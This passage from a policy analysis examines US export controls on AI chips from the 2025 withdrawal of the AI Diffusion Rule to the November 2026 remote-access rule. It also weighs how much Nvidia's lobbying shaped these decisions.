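The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two main reasons for the withdrawal in its formal announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Kessler said he was rejecting an "ill-conceived and counterproductive" policy and would share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries". He had told BIS enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a formal repeal and, at an unspecified time, a replacement.

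The complaint that the rule burdened companies had wide support. Warren, who wanted strict controls, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds conceded in July that critics had "rightfully" called the rule overly complicated, according to a Senate Banking Committee (2025) press release. They still wanted a replacement that would keep most AI infrastructure in the United States and impose strong security requirements on data centres abroad.

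Nvidia, Oracle and the seven senators had all argued that capped countries would buy Chinese chips, but BIS did not repeat this argument. It addressed Chinese chips in one of three guidance documents it issued the same day.

### Guidance on Huawei's chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies worldwide against using advanced Chinese AI chips and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

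BIS based this position on two rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law probably requires a licence both when a Chinese chip designer sends its design to a factory and when the factory sends back finished chips. BIS therefore presumed that anyone who made such chips without a licence had broken US export law. General Prohibition 10 forbids other people to buy, use, store, finance or service an item if they know about a violation connected with it. After BIS published its list, a data-centre operator in Riyadh could hardly claim that it knew of no problem with the Ascend 910C.

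The possible penalties included fines, loss of export privileges and prison. BIS made an exception for anyone who obtained a chip solely to test what it could do.

BIS's initial guidance said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS then published an updated press release, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on 16 May. The revised text only alerts industry to the "risks" of using the chips.

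Even the milder version of the guidance made Huawei less attractive to countries whose chip imports the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped. Huawei had approached Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates about buying its AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Middle East Eye. The Trump administration was removing the limits on Nvidia's sales to such countries while threatening customers who bought from Huawei.

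### Guidance on Chinese AI models and diversion

Another document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. It said exporters might need a licence to supply a cloud company that would train AI models for customers based in China. The licence requirement could also cover chips the cloud company already had and Americans who helped with the training.

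The warning applied only when someone knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A Malaysian cloud company that trained a shopping app's recommendation system for a Chinese customer would not have needed a licence on these grounds. The press release also mentioned inference, which means running finished models, but the policy statement covered only training.

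The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed eleven warning signs of smuggling. They included a buyer who had never received advanced chips before October 2022, a delivery to a home address, and a data centre that could not confirm it had enough electricity to run the equipment. BIS also advised suppliers to look closely at data centres larger than 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 5,500 Blackwell chips, at 130 kilowatts for each rack of 72.

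Much of this resembled the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements, such as checks on a buyer's parent company and signed statements about how the buyer would use the chips. But under the guidance, suppliers mostly collected this information for their own use. Small buyers did not have to certify their purchases to BIS, and approved operators did not have to report every six months where their chips were. BIS therefore gave up a worldwide view of the chip trade, which had been one of the best arguments for the rule.

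### Stated reasons and reported motives

The announcement did not mention tariffs, investment pledges or Trump's trip, though press reports had linked all three to the new policy. The published reasons may still have been sincere, since an official could believe that the caps insulted friendly governments and also see that removing them would help Trump make deals. *Do we have to alienate everybody?* (Combs, 2025) reported that in July 2025 Sacks was still criticising Biden's approach for alienating partners such as the Gulf states.

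Some of the reported plans fit poorly with the reasons BIS gave. Lowering the limit on small orders from 1,700 H100s to 500 would have burdened more companies, because buyers of quantities in between would then have needed a licence. One of Bloomberg's sources said officials also intended to impose new curbs on countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand. Separate negotiations would still have sorted countries by how much Washington trusted or needed them, but without a published list.

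Officials also disagreed in public about smuggling. Lutnick had spent the spring denouncing people who sent American chips to China. On 13 May, the day BIS published its eleven warning signs, Sacks told his audience in Riyadh that there was "a great deal of misunderstanding" about diversion.

The withdrawal undercut the plan to use chips as leverage in trade talks. Once the government stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, Polish, Swiss and Indian buyers could import Nvidia's chips without a US licence, so American negotiators had little to offer them. The negotiators kept their leverage over the 40 or so countries that the 2023 controls covered, including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. To regain it elsewhere, they needed the replacement rule. By late July, the administration was debating whether to issue one at all, according to two industry sources cited in Semafor's *Trump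 may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025).

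## What non-enforcement did in law

A US regulation stays in force until the agency that issued it publishes an amendment in the Federal Register, and BIS published none in May 2025. It promised in a press release to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule later, and Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime. The text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months. Most exporters could disregard it, but companies could not be sure whether a Chinese firm still needed a US licence to buy Nvidia's best chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

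### A promise and a repeal

A distributor that sold 5,000 H100s to a Polish company without a licence in June 2025 would still have been breaking the rule and relying on the government's promise not to enforce it. If the rule had been repealed, the sale would not have needed a licence under it. Officials could have withdrawn the promise as easily as they had made it. They would probably have struggled to punish the distributor for sales made before the withdrawal, but a repeal would have removed the risk.

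A repeal also settles what text remains, because the agency has to list each paragraph it deletes and any older wording it restores. BIS's press release did neither, so lawyers had to work out which controls applied. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) advised that the regulations "still remain unchanged" but that, for compliance purposes, the announcement appeared to return them to their state before the rule. It therefore thought the 2023 controls probably applied again and the control on model weights was effectively gone.

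BIS also changed its description of what it had done, though the change had no legal effect. Its press release first stated that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, as Akin Gump reported on 13 May. By 16 May, BIS had updated the release to state that the department had "announced" one, and Holland & Knight (2026) still used that wording a year later. "Initiated" was more accurate because the rescission still had to be completed, while "announced a rescission" is easy to mistake for a completed repeal.

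### How the older test came to depend on the new rule

The doubt about Chinese-owned buyers came from the way BIS had drafted the AI Diffusion Rule. Before January 2025, section 742.6 of the regulations required licences for top chips going to about 45 countries, and the parent-company test in section 744.23 covered Chinese-owned buyers everywhere else. The rule extended section 742.6's licence requirement to the whole world. That made a separate test redundant, so BIS moved it into the worldwide requirement. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. Exporters then wondered whether it had suspended the older test too, as another law firm, Crowell & Moring, explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

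BIS had moved the test only for the stronger of its two chip categories. The test had originally applied to both, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, and it stayed in section 744.23 for the weaker category. On the most permissive reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence for a mid-range chip but not for a Blackwell, a result that any official is unlikely to have intended.

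Taken literally, the promise not to enforce the rule also covered exports to China itself, because the licence requirement for sending the strongest chips there was in the same worldwide provision of section 742.6. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Hawkins, 2026) described the AI Diffusion Rule as the only regulation on the books that broadly restricted AI chip exports. If BIS had stopped enforcing all of it, exporters could have shipped Blackwells to Beijing. Exporters generally understood that BIS would keep enforcing the controls on the 45 or so countries, but BIS had said nothing about Chinese-owned buyers in the rest of the world. Everyone read some exception into the promise, but they disagreed about how large it was.

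### Two replacements that never appeared

A replacement rule would have ended the doubt. According to Hawkins, officials drafted two replacements but issued neither. In July 2025, while officials were debating whether to replace the rule at all, Semafor pointed out that having no replacement would give Trump more flexibility in trade talks with China, a priority for his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

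The Commerce Department proposed a tiered licensing plan in March 2026 and dropped it just over a week later because American AI companies objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. This may well have been the draft BIS sent to the White House's regulatory office in late February. The plan would have brought back some kind of tiers less than a year after officials condemned Biden's version for ranking friendly countries.

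### The memo and the notice

On Friday 29 May 2026, an unsigned memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", written by people outside the administration, began to circulate in Washington. According to Hawkins, the memo argued that in practice US rules no longer stopped Chinese companies from getting the best AI chips. It also claimed, without giving evidence, that BIS had confirmed this to a company in a written advisory opinion that spring.

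The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) responded on the Sunday morning with a notice acknowledging that companies had asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in countries that the earlier controls had not covered. "The answer is yes," it wrote. It said it had stopped enforcing only the "new compliance requirements" of the AI Diffusion Rule. The 2023 requirement was still part of the worldwide provision.

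A BIS official told Hawkins that the loophole had never existed and that anyone who had shipped chips to such buyers without a licence had broken the law. Other Trump officials disagreed. At least some of them believed that BIS's decisions in May 2025 had made the shipments legal until the notice appeared, and some export-control specialists privately agreed.

BIS had the better argument on legality. The worldwide requirement remained law for the whole period, as GAO had confirmed on 12 May, so an unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore was never strictly legal. BIS's account of its own promise is less convincing. According to the 2025 press release, which Baker McKenzie quoted at the time, enforcement officials were "not to enforce the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule". Morrison Foerster described the instruction as covering both the rule's licence and compliance requirements.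 A company accused of an illegal sale could have argued that it had relied on the government's statement.

Some exporters had understood the promise as BIS later explained it. Hawkins found that they kept applying for licences, including to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Baker McKenzie had also advised in May 2025 that the parent-company test still applied, but it cited section 744.23, which no longer covered the strongest chips. Its reasoning was sound only if one treated the repeal as already in effect. A year later, BIS reached the same result under section 742.6, which most people thought it had set aside.

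The BIS official also said the claim about an advisory opinion was false. When Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written form, the official gave a much weaker denial, saying the agency was reviewing its records.

In Congress, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, praised BIS for closing a loophole, although BIS said there was no loophole. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, criticised the administration for policies that might have accidentally let Chinese companies obtain America's best chips.

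### How many chips Chinese companies bought

The period of doubt lasted a little over a year, from 13 May 2025 to 31 May 2026. Some news outlets have reported it as 18 months, but that is the time between the withdrawal and the repeal.

There is no public data on how many chips Chinese-owned buyers obtained in that year. One unnamed person in the chip industry, whom Freifeld and Potkin (2026) described as having deep knowledge of the supply chain, estimated the number in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote on social media that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale". Five days later, Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had occurred.

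The estimate would matter a great deal if it were right. Even 200,000 B200s, the lowest number that fits "hundreds of thousands", would have a combined TPP of about 7.2 billion, which is more than nine country caps and nearly three times the computing power of all the Ascend chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. But Hawkins's caution seems more justified, because the estimate comes from one anonymous person, with no published method, and may include chips that Chinese companies were lawfully renting. To a supplier, a server that a Malaysian company will rent to ByteDance can look much like one that a Chinese subsidiary has bought.

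An Nvidia official told Freifeld and Potkin that the notice changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already imposed a licence requirement on it by letter. BIS sometimes uses such letters to bind a single company without amending the regulations. AMD was under a similar restriction, according to Hawkins. But the letters did not cover the companies that assemble Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers, which is how most customers buy them.

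An Nvidia official admitted to Hawkins that the company knew of the argument that server makers needed no licence. But a spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said that Nvidia's partners had always acted as though it did not exist. Nvidia probably knew more about its partners' sales than almost anyone else, but it had a strong reason to play them down.

BIS did not try to recover any chips. Data centres that had received them without a valid licence could go on using and servicing them "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026). This exemption is hard to reconcile with BIS's claim that the sales had always been illegal, because General Prohibition 10 also covers illegally exported Nvidia chips. BIS had invoked that prohibition a year earlier against users of Huawei's chips. The exemption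 makes more sense if officials suspected that some buyers had acted in good faith.

### The doubt about chip factories

The memo described a second possible loophole, for chips that Chinese companies design themselves and order from factories abroad. BIS had tried to control these with the companion regulation of 16 January 2025, known as the foundry due diligence rule. Under that rule, factories must presume that any advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS issued it after a 2024 case in which TSMC had made millions of processors for a customer that passed them to Huawei.

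The presumption has an effect only if a controlled chip needs a licence. If TSMC presumes that a processor for the Chinese company Tencent is a controlled chip, it still has to determine which provision requires a licence for the delivery. For deliveries outside the 45 or so countries, that was the worldwide provision of the AI Diffusion Rule. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that Trump's officials had arguably nullified the foundry rule by not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

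BIS denied this too, and it clearly had not meant to abandon the foundry rule. As recently as April 2026, it had given chip designers about eight more months to apply for approved status (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026), which would have been pointless if nobody needed approval. But the 31 May notice did not directly address the factories, and McGuire said this gap remained open.

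### The Treasury and the November 2026 rule

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* first reported that, by late August 2026, officials were working on a narrower rule against renting computing power. Tom's Hardware noted doubts about the Commerce Department's authority to issue it, since BIS had long held that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but it had not become law.

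The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule in mid-November, and its press release said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and then asks other departments for comments, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the arrangement unprecedented and concluded that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". That fits Bessent's complaint the week before that Commerce had stood in the way for months. The trade talks Bessent cared about had been a reason not to issue a replacement in July 2025, but his department was writing one sixteen months later.

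The rule came out a few days after Huang's resignation. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, linked his departure to scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have helped Bessent overcome Commerce's resistance, which may explain why the rule appeared in November. But officials had begun writing the rule by August, so the scandal can't explain why they started.

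### What BIS repealed and what it kept

In the preamble to the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". But in the spring it had insisted that it had been enforcing one part of that rule, an older test the rule had absorbed, against Chinese-owned buyers all along. The two statements are compatible only if that test does not count as part of the rule.

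BIS deleted the worldwide licence requirement, several of the licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It restored the licence requirements for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, so exporters no longer had to infer them from a press release.

Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule: the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception for unfinished chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An H100 that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Poland is therefore subject to US export law, although an ordinary Polish buyer needs no licence for it. Without that reach, BIS could hardly have controlled what foreign data centres do with chips that never enter the United States.

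BIS also tightened the foundry rule. A factory now has fewer ways to rebut the presumption if the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is based in a country that faces a licence requirement.

### The limit on renting

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to about 760 H100s, 330 B200s (fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks) or 200 of the chips in a GB300 system.

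The threshold is low compared with the quantities in the 2025 rule, under which a single buyer in a Tier 2 country could have imported more than twice as much every year through the small-order exception. It is also far too low for training a frontier model, since 760 H100s running at peak speed would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a Chinese start-up could still rent enough chips below the threshold to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users.

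An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources over a network and work as a unit. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would have trouble training one large model that way, since the chips in a training run exchange data constantly, but it could run finished models without much difficulty.

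BIS got around its old position on remote access by controlling the chips instead of the service. Renting out computing power is still not in itself an export, but a supplier needs permission to ship the hardware to a data centre that it knows will serve customers who rent computing power. Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concluded that the new rule narrowed the old position but did not completely overturn it.

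This scheme is harder to apply to chips that have already arrived. If a data centre in Frankfurt buys its chips for German customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, no chips cross a border. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, for which the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

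BIS will decide applications case by case, so this is not a ban. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it did not see the same security threat in them. The exemption could matter to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations.

The rule covers running AI models as well as training them, and it applies to civilian work. The May 2025 policy statement was much narrower on both points.

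### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the buyer's customers are. BIS described these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion.

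A chip for a data centre in Malaysia needs no licence if the company receiving it, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that BIS gets monthly reports in return. American companies must still obey the limit on renting to Chinese customers.

This gives American cloud companies a larger advantage in the five countries than the AI Diffusion Rule did. Under the 2025 rule, they would have had to meet the FedRAMP High standard and keep no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one Tier 2 country. Oracle's plans for Malaysia would probably have broken that limit, but it can now build there without one. A German or Japanese cloud company could have had the same status as Oracle in 2025, because its home country was in Tier 1. It now needs a licence for each Malaysian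 project, as does YTL, Nvidia's Malaysian partner.

With the caps gone, BIS no longer has to refuse Malaysian buyers' applications once the country reaches a fixed total. But those buyers also lost the presumption of approval that applied below the cap. A Malaysian company planning a data centre in 2025 could have calculated how many chips its country would get, whereas in late 2026 it has to persuade an official to approve its application.

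### The two rules compared

The table shows how the law treated an order of 5,000 H100s at four different times. In the last row, the Chinese customer uses the chips to train AI models for civilian purposes.

| Buyer | 2023 controls | AI Diffusion Rule as written | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | No licence | Licence, within Poland's cap | Licence on paper, not enforced | No licence |
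| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No licence | Licence, within Malaysia's cap | Licence on paper, not enforced | Licence |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No licence | Licence within the cap, or validated end user status | Licence on paper, not enforced | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence | Licence | Disputed until BIS's notice of 31 May 2026 | Licence |
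| Polish data centre renting the chips to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence, within Poland's cap | Licence on paper, not enforced | Licence |

The AI Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power most countries could have, whether or not any of it reached China. The 2026 rule instead limits what Chinese companies can use, wherever the chips are. Under it, companies from countries such as Poland and Switzerland can buy as many chips as they like for their own use, which removes those countries' main grievance.

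The new rule also abandons the Biden administration's aim of keeping the largest training clusters in the United States and closely allied countries. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates still need licences, as they have since 2023, but the rule does not limit how much BIS can approve for them. It does not restore the worldwide view of chip sales that BIS gave up in May 2025. Outside the countries with a licence requirement, BIS again depends on suppliers to find out who their customers are and who owns them.

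The 2026 rule is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule on renting chips. The AI Diffusion Rule affected Chinese customers of foreign clouds mainly by controlling model weights, and that control did not apply to developers that published their weights. Under the 2026 rule, renting 1,000 H100s is enough to require a licence, whatever the developer does with the finished model.

### Nvidia's response

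Nvidia had begun to restrict its customers' Chinese business before the rule came out. In early November 2026 it was reportedly telling foreign cloud companies that they had to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A cloud company could meet that condition and still be far above the new government threshold. For example, a company that rented 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies would be providing them with about 63 million TPP, more than five times the limit.

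Morales (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, that after the rule's release Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. In January 2025, Nvidia had responded to a new chip rule by publicly attacking the administration that wrote it. This time it passed on the government's warning, five days after losing the chief executive who had argued for looser controls.

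## How much Nvidia's pressure mattered

Nvidia, Oracle, the Polish government and seven Republican senators all wanted officials to loosen or drop the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would probably have fallen in May 2025 even if Nvidia hadn't campaigned against it, because the Trump administration had its own reasons for dropping it. Nvidia and other companies probably had more effect on the next 18 months, when officials did not replace the rule. Both judgements rest on comparing decisions, since no public record shows what Huang asked Trump to do about the rule.

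### Why a lobby that agrees with the government is hard to judge

*The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits a lobby's success into a baseline, which is how often the lobby would have got its way without doing anything, and the difference that lobbying made.

Nvidia's lobbying could have had less effect under Trump, whose administration withdrew the rule, than under Biden, whose administration issued it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lobbying raised the chance of Trump's officials dropping the rule from 85 to 90 per cent. Nvidia would nearly always seem to have won, but its lobbying would have changed the result only one time in twenty. If the same lobbying had raised the chance under Biden from 2 to 12 per cent, its effect would have been twice as large, even though Nvidia would usually have lost.

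*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mostly give free help, such as research, political intelligence and labour, to politicians who already agree with them. A member of Congress cares about more issues than her staff can handle, so help with one issue lets her do more about it without changing her opinions. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies. Political scientists had long explained lobbying either as a trade, typically campaign money for votes, or as persuasion, and neither theory explains that pattern well.

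Hall and Deardorff wrote about Congress, but Commerce Department officials are short of time too. On this theory, Nvidia could have influenced officials without changing their minds, by leading them to act sooner, use its arguments or put their effort into something else.

Money is a poor predictor of which side wins a lobbying fight. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years and found no consistent link between lobbying spending and success, according to Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2015) used the same data and reported that the side with more high-level officials won 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the side with more campaign contributions.

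By that measure, Trump's inauguration helped Nvidia more than any lobbying it paid for. But the 78 per cent probably overstates how much officials can help a cause, because Mahoney and Baumgartner also argue that officials prefer to lead on issues where they expect to win, so some of them were joining a side that was already winning.

Newer research finds that lobbyists have more influence than earlier studies suggested. *How Lobbying Matters* (Garlick, Junk and Brown, 2025) reviews studies with better data and methods, and concludes that lobbyists get results by trading money for access, supplying information and building coalitions. Nvidia did something like all of these in 2025, so its modest spending doesn't prove that it achieved little.

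### Nvidia and the rest of the industry

Officials' actions suggest that Nvidia's pressure was not decisive. After Huang met Trump on 31 January, they spent February working on tougher controls, and in late April they were considering a lower limit on small orders. BIS also left out of its announcement the argument about Chinese chips that Huang had been pressing. The rule's withdrawal went further than Huang's public request, which was only to change it.

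Some evidence suggests that Nvidia's pressure did matter. Huang made his appeal in Washington a week before the decision leaked, and Sacks later complained that the rule had restricted "diffusion", the word Huang had used. But that word is in the rule's title, so Sacks could have made the point without Huang's influence.

Nvidia also had influence that did not depend on lobbying. Trump wanted to announce big AI deals in the Gulf, and Saudi Arabia and the Emirates mainly wanted Nvidia's chips. The administration would have had a reason to let Nvidia sell more of them even without Finkle's statement.

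There is a stronger case that pressure from the industry as a whole was decisive. If it was, officials should have met the demands that the companies shared, and they did. Nearly all the companies disliked the caps on friendly countries, and officials dropped them.

The industry had also prepared for Trump to keep the rule. Dangor reported that Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, asked congressional leaders in January to overturn it if Trump did not. Congress never did. The companies had made most of their arguments by mid-March, so industry pressure alone does not explain why the decision to withdraw the rule came in May.

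### Foreign governments and separate deals

The allies' complaints gave BIS a good public reason for withdrawing the rule, but they were probably not the main reason. Officials who mainly wanted to satisfy offended allies could have moved Poland, Switzerland and Israel to Tier 1 and kept the caps for everyone else. Trump also threatened Switzerland with tariffs, which does not suggest he worried much about offending it. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had more influence because they were offering large investments and Trump was about to visit.

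Officials who wanted to bargain country by country would have abolished the caps, because a published quota weakens their negotiating position. But they would have kept the worldwide licence requirement, so that every government still needed something from Washington. The plan reported in April did both.

The May decision fits that pattern of bargaining only for the countries that had needed licences since 2023, including the Gulf states. Everywhere else, officials gave up their bargaining power. The law firm Steptoe (2025) suggested at the time that Washington might expand licensing to gain leverage, but the government did not do so until November 2026. The wish to bargain therefore helps explain why Trump's officials disliked the tiers, but not why they did not replace them.

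### Biden's policy and the May deadline

Trump waited 113 days after taking office to withdraw the rule and kept the main restrictions on China, which suggests that he was not simply trying to undo Biden's work. In April his administration restricted a chip that Biden had allowed Nvidia to sell in China. He moved faster on Biden's subsidies for chip factories, creating a new office in March to take over much of that work, according to Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. But the rule was easy to abandon because it came from the Biden administration, and nobody in the new one had to defend it.

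The rule's complexity and its deadline explain the timing much better. Officials acted shortly before 15 May, complained about the paperwork and settled for a stopgap, as would be expected if those factors were decisive. BIS was also poorly equipped to manage caps for about 150 countries. Feng and Allyn described an exodus of senior staff in February, including the government's most senior export-control expert.

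Officials could have postponed the compliance deadline, so it forced them to make a decision but did not require them to withdraw the rule. The deadline and Trump's wish for deals in the Gulf together best explain the withdrawal. By then, companies including Nvidia had made the rule easy to criticise.

### The H20 restriction and its reversal

The H20 dispute is the best test of Nvidia's influence because the Trump administration decided against the company and then reversed its decision. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, lawmakers from both parties asked for restrictions on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Feng and Allyn cited a report by The Information that Chinese companies bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. Much of that must have been undelivered orders, because Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion in H20 sales in the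 quarter that ended on 27 April.

On 4 April, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head. Five days later, Feng and Allyn reported that the White House had put its planned H20 restrictions on hold, which made it look as if the dinner had changed US policy.

That same day, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, according to Nvidia's 15 April filing. The government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and later said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue, and Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion in H20s.

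Huang kept lobbying, travelling with Trump, testifying before Congress and courting allies in the White House, according to a *New York Times* account excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. AI Exec's *How Nvidia beat the AI chip ban*, a newsletter summary of the same account, describes Huang and Sacks, one of those allies, as agreeing that Biden's limits should be looser. After the chip deal with the Emirates, they argued that American technology should be the world's standard, like the dollar.

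China was also putting pressure on Washington. It had responded to Trump's tariffs by halting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. According to Fortune (2025), this probably helped restore H20 sales to China. After talks in London in June, the United States agreed to lift some export controls in return for easier access to rare earths. Bessent told Congress that month that chips were not part of the exchange, and cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was getting tougher.

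Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to approve H20 licences. Bessent now called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Lutnick told Reuters much the same: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025).

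It is hard to tell whether officials planned from the start to use the H20 ban as a bargaining chip. In April they gave a security reason and no end date, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that they first described it that way in July. But Rhodium also points out that the government restricted the H20 on the day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent, and that it never turned its letter to Nvidia into a published rule. A restriction made only by letter was easy to trade away.

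Rhodium credited both Nvidia's persuasion and China's hold over rare earths, which seems right. Washington needed to offer something because of China's pressure. Huang had spent months telling officials that selling the H20 would be good for America, which helps explain why they were willing to offer it.

Huang played down his influence on Trump, telling reporters in Beijing, "I don't think I changed his mind" (Newsday, 2025). He had little to gain from claiming otherwise, since he might need Trump's help again.

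In August, Trump credited Huang with winning a smaller concession. He said that he had wanted 20 per cent of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China in exchange for the licences, and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15 (Fortune (2025)). At the early 2025 rate of $4.6 billion a quarter, the reduction would be worth $230 million a quarter. Trump may have exaggerated the negotiation, but this is the clearest public account of Huang changing the terms of a government decision.

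The reversal came two months after the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, so it is weak evidence of Huang's influence in May. The April defeat is more relevant, because Nvidia lost billions of dollars to a decision it had tried to prevent. The same administration is unlikely to have dropped a worldwide rule a month later simply because Nvidia asked.

### Nvidia's wins and losses

Nvidia won another fight in December 2025, when lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before exporting to arms-embargoed countries. Huang met Trump to argue against it and called it "even more detrimental to the United States than the AI Diffusion Act", meaning the AI Diffusion Rule (TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*). The White House also opposed the act, according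 to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

| Decision | Nvidia's interest | White House position | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule issued, January 2025 | No rule | For the rule | Lost |
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | Unrestricted sales | For the restriction | Lost |
| AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn, May 2025 | A looser rule or none | For withdrawal | Won |
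| H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Licences | For licences | Won |
| GAIN AI Act dropped, December 2025 | No act | Against the act | Won |
| Limit on renting chips, November 2026 | Sales to foreign data centres | For the limit | Lost |

Nvidia got what it wanted whenever the White House agreed with it. This is weak evidence of how much Nvidia's pressure mattered, because the president or his departments made all but one of these decisions, and lobbying may have helped form their positions. The exception was the GAIN AI Act, where Nvidia's influence on Congress can't be separated from the White House's.

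The change of president is the simplest explanation for why Nvidia failed to stop the rule in January 2025 but saw it withdrawn in May. Nvidia opposed the rule for similar reasons under both presidents, and the Biden administration, which had written it, issued it anyway. The comparison isn't perfect, because Nvidia also lobbied harder in 2025 and Huang became personally involved.

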